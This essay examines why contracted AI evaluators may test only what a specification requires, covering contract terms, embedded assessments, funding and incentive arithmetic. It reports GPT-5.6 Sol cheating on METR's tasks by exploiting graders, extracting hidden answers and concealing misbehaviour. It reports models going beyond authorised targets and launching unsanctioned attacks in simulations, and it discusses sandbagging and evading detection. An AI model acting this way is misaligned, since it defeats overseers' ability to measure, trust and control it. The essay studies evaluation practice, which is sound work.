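# Why contracted AI evaluators may test only what the specification requires, and how to give them reason to do more

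## What contracted evaluators do and what the letter of a specification leaves out

Third-party AI evaluation is the testing of an AI model, or of the safety evidence behind it, by an organisation other than the company that built the model. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their own safety tests before a release, and increasingly they also hire or host outside evaluators. These evaluators try to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or whether it could take over the work of AI research. The evaluator usually works from a specification, a written statement of what to test, by what method and against what threshold, and carries it out by following a fixed test procedure called a protocol. An evaluator who follows the protocol carefully and reports the result truthfully has kept the agreement, but may still have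 passed over the most important fact about the model.

### One model, three measurements

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI's communications and legal staff had reviewed and approved the text. METR had set out to measure the model's time horizon, a metric of AI ability introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that the model is expected to complete successfully half the time. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model can work unattended.

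The procedure appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to make the attempt, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. The predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

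p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β is the steepness with which success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half.

To fit the curve, METR must mark every run as a success or a failure, which was difficult for GPT-5.6 Sol because it cheated so much. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy to score better. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run on the same harness. A harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which an evaluator operates a model.

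| How METR scored the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none published |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR published all three figures and called none of them a robust measurement. Each figure, as an estimate of ability, depends on a different assumption about what the model would have done if it had followed the rules. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that it would always have failed, and counting them as successes assumes that it would always have succeeded. Discarding them is safe only if the remaining runs are a fair sample, which they were not, because they left METR with no data for several of the long tasks from which it learns most about a strong model.

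If METR had reported only the result under its standard rule, readers would have seen an estimate of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, and had little reason to question it. The interval is somewhat wider than the historical norm, which METR (2026) put at about a factor of two in each direction in a January note on the limits of time horizons. The estimate is roughly level with that for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below that for its Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out. It is also under 16 hours, the point above which METR considers its current tasks unreliable. The report would have been true, but readers would not have learned that one scoring decision changes the estimate by a factor of more than twenty.

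This case has limits as an example. The additional figures revealed no hidden danger. METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals and fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety policy. The figures did show that the test could not settle the question, which anyone deciding about a release would want to know. METR had also written the scoring rule itself and was free to depart from it. An evaluator bound to someone else's rule might have found the same thing and had no obvious reason to publish it.

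### The parties to an evaluation

The developer trains the model and is usually also the client, who commissions the evaluation. The evaluator tests the model or reviews the developer's evidence, sometimes for a fee. A regulator can set minimum requirements and punish breaches, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that participation was still voluntary at the end of 2025. The public, which here includes users, investors and insurers, lives with the consequences and can read any published summary, but rarely sees the contract. The same paper found that developers and evaluators generally negotiate terms case by case and in confidence, and that developers have considerable influence over timing, scope and publication.

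The closest older institution is the certification laboratory, a private body that tests products against a standard, usually for a fee from the manufacturer. Brundage and colleagues use the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer products, to show that companies will pay for certification voluntarily if buyers avoid uncertified goods. Outside testers of AI do a wider range of jobs than a product laboratory does, though. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, some evaluators repeat or review the developer's own tests to confirm them, and some provide expertise that the developer lacks. Others do open-ended testing, choosing what to look for and how. An evaluator hired to confirm the developer's tests works within the developer's framework, and so has the least opportunity to notice what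 that framework omits.

### False reports, careless work and letter-only testing

Bad evaluations can have causes other than dishonesty or carelessness. A dishonest evaluator reports what it knows to be untrue, such as results for runs that never took place. A careless one does what the protocol requires, but does it badly. In METR's procedure, software and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then check them. An evaluator who skimmed the flagged runs of GPT-5.6 Sol would have missed some of the cheating and reported too high a figure in good faith.

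Letter-only testing means doing everything the specification requires and nothing more, even where its purpose suggests further work. The imagined report with the single figure of 11.3 hours is an example. Brundage and colleagues observe that financial auditors distinguish sharply between error and fraud, but letter-only testing is neither, and the evaluator has broken no rule. If a second competent evaluator repeats the protocol, the number will be much the same, so repeating the test, which is the obvious way to catch fraud or error, does not detect letter-only testing.

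The problem is the difference between what the evaluator examined and what readers think it examined. Auditors call this the expectations gap. The public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but the auditor's mandate is more modest. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in AI, where a narrow scope can let a company meet its commitments "in form but not in substance".

A test can be narrow without being flawed. Fixed protocols make results comparable, and an evaluator can say plainly where its work ended. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, based in part on five tasks and ten business days of access. In its summary, METR said that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or tried to assess the model's alignment (whether it behaves as people intend). Such disclosure does much to narrow the expectations gap, but it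 provides no evidence about whatever lay outside the five tasks.

### What going further can mean

Doing more sometimes means putting more effort into a test that the specification already requires. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's strongest performance or its worst behaviour, and much of it is choosing and adjusting the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much that choice can affect results on a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player must work out. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its best score was 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The gap was wider at the low-effort setting, where the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

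ARC Prize published both sets of scores because one shows how models compare under identical, minimal conditions and the other shows how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it. Someone worried about dangerous capabilities will usually care more about the higher score. Yet an evaluator whose specification named only the standard harness could report 62.7% and fully comply. Computing costs would hardly have justified leaving out the higher score, since the run that reached 99.9% cost about $19,000 and the one that reached 62.7% cost about $26,000.

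Evaluators can also go further by running a test that nobody required. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that adversarial testing, in which testers attack a model's safeguards as a malicious user would, can reveal weaknesses that tests prescribed in advance might miss. The idea for a new test often comes from an accident. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK government's AI Security Institute studied a closely related concern in simulated security tests and found that Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The set-ups differed,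 and both results may well be right. But if a specification had required only one of these tests, anyone relying on the results would have seen only one of two opposite rankings of the models.

An evaluator may also see something by chance and have to decide whether to report it. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol were aimed at capability, not alignment, but METR still reported that the model had overt undesirable tendencies, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour. It based this partly on its own observations and partly on incidents that OpenAI had shared. It also reported that the model reasoned about the evaluation environment. Such reporting requires no additional runs, only an evaluator willing to write down what it learned and an agreement that allows it to publish.

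### Why a longer specification does not close the gap

Adding requirements to the specification helps up to a point, but its author writes it before the test and can list only the failures that someone has already thought of. OpenAI, for example, wrote its test for straying models after a model had strayed. Even a sensible rule can stop working when circumstances change. Scoring cheated attempts as failures gives a usable number while cheating is rare, but it stopped doing so once GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated its way through whole tasks. Each item added to a specification is also another metric to meet, and according to Goodhart's law, people who must meet a metric will optimise for it at the expense of what it was meant to capture.

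All of this also applies to kettles, but kettles change little from year to year, and the people who write their standards can learn from decades of fires and scalds. Evaluators of frontier AI have no settled technical standards, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, and the systems they test keep changing. Brundage and colleagues write that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and that the field has not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new examination.

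Tests become less useful over time. In November 2026 METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. For now, then, an evaluator cannot simply leave a machine to work out what else to test and has to use skilled people's time.

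Unlike an ordinary product, an AI model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. Brundage and colleagues list several ways in which this and related problems spoil a test, including overfitting to known test questions and sandbagging, deliberate underperformance to stay below a safety threshold. The longer a protocol stays fixed, the greater the chance that a model has met something like it in training, and the weaker the evidence from a clean result. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, reasoning that OpenAI would probably also catch worse tendencies, but said it might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to evade detection. METR believes conventional testing before release cannot rule this out, because doing so takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

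So part of the work depends on the evaluator using its own judgement, during the test, about matters the client never listed. The client already has what it agreed to. Most of the benefit of a further finding would go to the public, which is not party to the agreement, while the evaluator would have to spend staff time on it and might displease the developer, who decides whom to invite next time. What would make an evaluator do the extra work?

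## The terms AI evaluators work under today

Evaluators' contracts partly explain why they may test only what the specification requires. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) ends with excerpts from the company's agreements with outside organisations that test its models before release. OpenAI explains there that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some decline it. The compensation can be direct payment or help with the cost of running the model, and it never depends on the results. This rule removes the most basic conflict of interest, in which an evaluator earns more for favourable results, but it gives evaluators no reason to test beyond the specification. An evaluator on a fixed fee that keeps testing for a week after completing the protocol pays for that week itself and earns nothing extra, even if it finds something.

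The clauses on publication matter more. The evaluator may use its work for research and academic publication if the use is not commercial, it discloses nothing confidential, and OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. The contract defines confidential information broadly, to include the evaluator's own work product, the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, and the terms of the agreement itself. An evaluator would therefore also need permission to tell readers that a clause had kept it from examining something.

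One excerpt ends the duty of confidence after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research results that come from a version of the technology open to the general public. Two years is a long wait in a field where, as Brundage and colleagues warned, an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within weeks. Because the research exemption covers only public versions, an evaluator who finds a flaw in the week before a release needs OpenAI's approval to publish it, even though a stranger who finds the same flaw a week later through an ordinary account needs no approval.

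OpenAI says it conducts the review to protect confidential material and check facts, and it lists evaluators who have published after review, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers. It describes its independent evaluations as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods to a particular capability. For GPT-5, it gave cybersecurity and biology testers versions of the model with and without safeguards, and it let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. When it released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it asked outside experts to criticise its methods, then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This creates a public record of suggestions from outside the original plan, including those the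 developer rejects.

### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator normally has limited access to the model it tests. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, it ran 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API, which lets outside programs use a model. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on a small amount of further evidence that Anthropic shared.

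In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give a team of outside evaluators much closer access, which would be continuing and "employee-like". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). People in the field call this arrangement an embedded assessment, in which outside staff work inside the developer with access to internal models and records. Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The pledge commits a company to having an evaluator, but each contract determines how much that evaluator may examine.

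Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels, described in detail in a Japanese news article (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). At the lowest level, Anthropic decides what information a narrowly defined study needs, and the evaluator may publish only with Anthropic's approval. At the middle level, the evaluator sees more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still have certain categories of information removed, but the evaluator may say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. At the top level, the evaluator has the same publication rights and access like an employee's.

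METR is the only evaluator at the top level. Six of its staff have company hardware, workspace and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture, and they may not share what they learn with the rest of METR. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it decides what falls within the redaction categories (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), so its decision stands if they disagree over a particular passage.

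SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, has worked on narrower terms. Its pilot review, published in July 2026, covered the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argues that its models are safe enough. SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 more pages, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Anthropic could have refused publication or cut the text. It has said it will consider wider access once SecureBio finishes reviewing the August report.

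The third partner is Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. It added that many details of how embedded evaluation will work were still open.

OpenAI signed its own agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating four specific claims about whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, in which the nonprofit research lab's staff will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a model earns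 a high score by exploiting the scoring method.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Its brief includes failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, though Goodfire has reportedly turned down an acquisition worth more than $5 billion, which suggests it wants more than OpenAI's money.

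The table leaves out Goodfire because Goodfire's main audience is inside OpenAI. "Pilot rules" refers to the common protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which cover disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication.

| Arrangement | Payment | Scope | Access | Duration | Publication | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts (2025) | Offered to all; never tied to results | OpenAI names the capability; evaluator chooses methods | Early versions of a model, sometimes without safeguards | Varies by project | Only with OpenAI's written approval | OpenAI decides |
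| OpenAI and Transluce | None; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI's alignment tests, by agreement | A few models, raw reasoning, selected records | Six weeks | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can seek redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Executives, then a board committee |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI's policy is to offer it | Four claims about subversion, by agreement | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Four months | Two reports; no redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable | Pilot rules |
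| OpenAI and METR | None, by METR's policy | One agreed training run; METR sets priorities within it | Versions saved during training, test and monitoring records | First phase covers one run | Pilot rules | Pilot rules |
| Anthropic and METR | None, by METR's policy | Risk levels, incidents and safeguards | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Continuing | No veto; redaction in fixed categories | Anthropic decides what fits a category |
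| Anthropic and SecureBio (first review) | Unclear | One section of a risk report | Full report, 110 further pages, answers to questions | Two months of questions | Anthropic could refuse or redact | Anthropic decides |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic pays | Models, alignment and safeguards; details open | More limited than METR's so far | Five-year investment plan | More limited than METR's so far | No settled rules |

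In most of these arrangements, the developer and the evaluator agreed on a subject before the work began, and the developer had usually said beforehand what interested it. In September OpenAI published four areas for outside assessment, summarised in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). They include testing safeguards and reviewing safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing the risks of some activity adequately. OpenAI wrote that the access it grants should let assessors "identify risks we may have missed". This seems to be a sincere invitation to go beyond the protocol, but an evaluator who ignores it breaks no term of any agreement in the table.

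Transluce works under one term that makes it easier to follow a lead. It can ask for more access during the six weeks. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Refusing therefore has a downside for OpenAI, and an evaluator who thought of the right question gets some credit even without an answer.

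### Who pays whom

Accenture is the only evaluator discussed here that is known to be paid by a developer for the work. Anthropic funds it directly but argues that the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. The two already do a good deal of business together. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

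This is awkward for Anthropic, whose own definition of independence rules out holding shares in the company under evaluation or depending on it financially or operationally. A defender could argue that Accenture depends on Anthropic relatively little, because it is a very large firm with many other clients. It could probably lose this contract more easily than a small nonprofit could lose access to the models it exists to study. That would make Accenture freer to do work that displeases Anthropic, but would not give it any particular reason to do so.

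METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it declines donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Most of its income comes from philanthropists, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. Even so, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Transluce is also taking no payment for its OpenAI pilot.

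Both organisations do accept help in kind. OpenAI is paying for Transluce's computing and lending it equipment and desks. METR uses what it calls significant free tokens, the units in which developers charge for the use of a model. A theft in March 2026 gives some idea of the scale. Someone stole one of METR's access keys and used up $600,000 worth of credits, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. METR was not paying for those credits, and nobody noticed the theft for weeks.

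METR's founder has acknowledged this kind of dependence in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, listing the free access that developers provided for evaluations and adding that several also provided it for research unconnected with any particular evaluation. A donation can replace a lost fee, but an evaluator that loses access to an unreleased model can't get it elsewhere, because only one company has the model.

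In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff and whatever authority it has inside Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wishes. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to withdraw. The argument about revocable access is hard to answer, since a voluntary arrangement is revocable by definition. Some of what METR has published about Anthropic was unwelcome, which counts against the argument about friendship.

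*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and the tests they ran on it, to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves roughly 166 by outsiders, or a little over two per card. The same few outside organisations work with different developers, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. Funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and was significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

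The mapping has two weaknesses. It counts a quick benchmark run the same as months of work, and it relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, so any undisclosed payments would make the true situation worse than the mapping shows. Still, the 68% gives some indication of how much outside testing there is. For most of the evidence in a system card, nobody outside the company could have looked further.

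### What a finding earns if the client can hold it back

In its earliest work with developers, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* asks people not to describe these tests as audits. It explains that METR had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and that there was no formal expectation that the findings would influence a release.

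By June 2026, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could publish its findings, but it disclosed in a footnote that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material and intellectual property, and it reported that the review did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. It supported the arrangement as a step forward and thought it reasonable for developers to check reports for trade secrets, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

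METR's account is good evidence that OpenAI used its power lightly on that occasion. It is weaker evidence of how such a power affects evaluators in general, because an evaluator who expects a refusal can avoid it by not running the test, and a record of edits would not show the omission.

A nonprofit evaluator that takes no fee relies on its published work to attract donors and recruits and to give the public a reason to listen to it. Once it has finished the protocol, it may have an idea for a further test of an unreleased model. That test would take staff hours whatever it showed, but the nonprofit would gain reputation from it only if the client allowed publication, and the client never asked for the test and may dislike the result. An uneventful result would be easy to publish but would add little to the nonprofit's reputation. The client's right to block publication therefore reduces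 the reward most for the discoveries that would have justified the extra work.

Evaluators can have motives besides reputation. People who join a safety nonprofit tend to care whether a dangerous fault gets fixed, and a developer can fix one without the public hearing about it. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them. This helps evaluators who would have tested beyond the specification anyway, but a commercial firm considering a week of unbilled work has less to gain from it.

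The newer contracts replace the veto with a right to redact, and let the evaluator say that something is missing. Apollo Research calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge.

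METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In November 2026 Anthropic put this kind of arrangement to a hard test by removing from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the fixed categories in its October announcement, and said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

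On the same day, METR published a review that partly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had been blunter in an earlier review, in October. According to 春夏冬, it accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' abilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. Anthropic had the right to veto that review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

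So an evaluator can publish criticism under these terms, and at least one has done so repeatedly. But where the evidence is redacted, readers must take the criticism on trust. METR has spent years earning that trust. A newer evaluator could best earn it by showing its evidence, so it gains much less from publishing a conclusion without that evidence.

Two further clauses influence what evaluators work on, perhaps in ways their drafters did not intend. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. Work on that model adds nothing to the public report, so an evaluator with six weeks and a reputation to build has a reason to spend the time on released models, which other people can already test. The other clause bars Apollo from publishing information based on discussions with OpenAI's employees unless Apollo can establish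 the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, a step called attestation. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. There are sound reasons for this rule, since casual remarks can be wrong, but it makes following up a tip more work.

### Talking to employees

Tips matter because an evaluator who wants to look beyond the protocol needs to know where to look, and the people who built the model know best where it misbehaves. Critics of OpenAI's pilots focused on this. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "tell you what you're missing". She said the assessors had very narrow access, and only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all. None could read the company's internal Slack,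 where staff discuss their work.

Under Apollo's terms, for example, OpenAI approves a list of employees with whom the assessors may speak. If someone not on the list approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee worried about a model would therefore have to raise the concern in front of OpenAI, or at least with its knowledge.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and can obtain statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said that OpenAI was giving them deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Transluce says that its access is not "employee-level". Mowshowitz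 welcomes the programme, given that nobody forced OpenAI to do anything, but concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised in September. Both judgements seem right, because the pilots give evaluators far more to work with than an API does but still let OpenAI largely choose whom they can speak to.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR,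 an AI evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts conflict, and the public facts do not settle which is right. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, a researcher there who read the news and was unsure what the rules allowed had a new reason to say less to outsiders, including evaluators. Clear written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator would help and would place little burden on OpenAI.

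### Common standards and a legal duty

Evaluators have tried to avoid negotiating each of these points from scratch. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for an evaluation. METR, SecureBio and Transluce are early adopters, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. A common format lets readers compare how much freedom each evaluator had, which is difficult when the terms are scattered through footnotes and blog posts or hidden by a confidentiality clause.

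On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum went further in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, with more than a hundred signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They asked for independent evaluators with full editorial control, and for several evaluating organisations at each company, with permission to disagree in public. Evaluators would have the access of a highly privileged employee and could speak freely to the company's board. They could publish their findings and evidence, subject to time-limited redactions for a short list of reasons such as security and privacy, and the company could not retaliate against them.

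The demand about retaliation is the most relevant to evaluators who test only what the specification requires. The signatories want protection for evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions, and also for those who choose "reasonable evaluation methods" or discover information that the company dislikes. They also want funding that would continue despite a dispute with the company. An evaluator with that protection would no longer have to fear retaliation for running an extra test, but would still have to pay for it.

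The current contracts fall well short of the minimum conditions in the letter. The letter's signatories would bar evaluators that have other significant commercial business with the developer, but Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture the day the letter came out. Jacob Steinhardt, the head of Transluce, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted a pilot that offered narrower access and gave OpenAI the right to request redaction of any non-public information. Transluce calls the pilot a first step and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. The bargain is reasonable for a small organisation, but it also shows that minimum conditions have little force while the developer can choose an evaluator who will accept less.

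Governments may change these terms. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how they could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Brundage and colleagues had found participation entirely voluntary, but developers subject to the law will need an outside auditor. This guarantees auditors some work, but it does not by itself make them look beyond what the law requires, since they can satisfy a statutory list to the letter as easily as a contractual one.

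## Working out whether an extra test pays the evaluator

An evaluator that has met every requirement on a list still has to decide whether to keep testing. To help explain that decision, the example below compares what an extra week of testing would cost with what it would earn. The evaluator is a commercial firm that cares only about money, and the figures are invented.

### The calculation

The client pays the firm $400,000 for completing the protocol, whether or not the firm does anything more. A further week of open-ended testing would cost the firm $60,000 and would have a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw that the protocol misses. If the firm finds one and reports it, its better reputation brings in $200,000 of other work. But there is a 30% chance that the client will take its future business elsewhere, and that business is worth $1 million. On average, a firm that works the extra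 week ends up with

$400,000 − $60,000 + 0.10 × ($200,000 − 0.30 × $1,000,000) = $330,000

If the firm skips the week it keeps the whole fee, but the flaw may still be there. A flaw that exists has a 20% chance of surfacing later and of someone tracing it to the firm's narrow testing. Call the firm's loss in that event L, which could include lost clients, legal damages or both. On average, a firm that skips the week ends up with

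$400,000 − 0.10 × 0.20 × L = $400,000 − 0.02L

The week pays only if $330,000 is more than $400,000 − 0.02L. So 0.02L must exceed $70,000, and L must exceed $3.5 million, almost nine times the fee.

Of that $70,000, $60,000 is the cost of the week. The other $10,000 is the firm's expected loss from finding a flaw. The firm has a 10% chance of finding one, and reporting it would earn the firm $200,000 in reputation but cost it an average of $300,000 in lost business. Changing one term of the contract at a time gives very different thresholds.

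| Terms | Cost of the week to the firm | Average result of reporting a flaw | The week pays if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $60,000 | −$100,000 | ($60,000 + $10,000) / 0.02 = $3.5 million |
| The client cannot drop the firm | $60,000 | +$200,000 | ($60,000 − $20,000) / 0.02 = $2 million |
| The contract pays for the week | $0 | −$100,000 | $10,000 / 0.02 = $0.5 million |
| The firm cannot publish the finding | $60,000 | −$300,000 | ($60,000 + $30,000) / 0.02 = $4.5 million |

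In the last row the firm still tells the client what it found, so it risks losing the client and gets no public credit. If the contract pays for the week and prevents the client from dropping the firm, the firm gains from the week even when L is zero, because it bears no cost and can expect $20,000 in reputation.

Raising the fee has no direct effect, because the fee appears on both sides and cancels out. It may even do harm. If a more generous client is worth $1.5 million in future business instead of $1 million, the threshold rises to $4.25 million. The threshold also depends heavily on the two probabilities. Halving the chance of finding a flaw raises it to $6.5 million, and doubling the chance that someone traces a missed flaw to the firm lowers it to $1.75 million.

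The example favors the extra week by assuming that a week's testing would catch any flaw that exists. If flaws are more common and the week catches only some of them, the arithmetic still holds, provided that people blame the firm equally for a missed flaw whether or not it looked. But they may blame it more if it looked, because a firm that looked and missed something can seem incompetent, while one that never looked can point to its contract.

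The public, by contrast, gains from the week's search whenever catching the flaw would prevent more than $600,000 of harm, since a 10% chance of preventing that much is worth the $60,000. A flaw that would do $3 million of damage is well worth a week's search, but under the original terms the firm would search only if its own loss would be more than $3 million.

### Why the required tests get the effort

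*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) gives economists' standard account of why people neglect work that nobody measures. It models a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. In the paper's example, teachers can spend their time on the basic skills that standardised tests measure or on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. A bonus for test scores gives them a reason to shift time towards the basic skills.

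In the simplest version of the model, apart from pay, the worker cares only about total effort, t₁ + t₂, where t₁ is effort on the measured task and t₂ is effort on the unmeasured one. The employer pays a bonus of α for each unit of t₁ and nothing for t₂. Moving a unit of effort from the second task to the first earns the worker α without adding to total effort, so the worker moves all of it, however small α is. An employer who values the second task may therefore do better with a fixed wage and no bonus. This relies on Holmström and Milgrom's assumption that people will do some work without extra reward and, with no bonus at stake, will divide it as the employer wishes.

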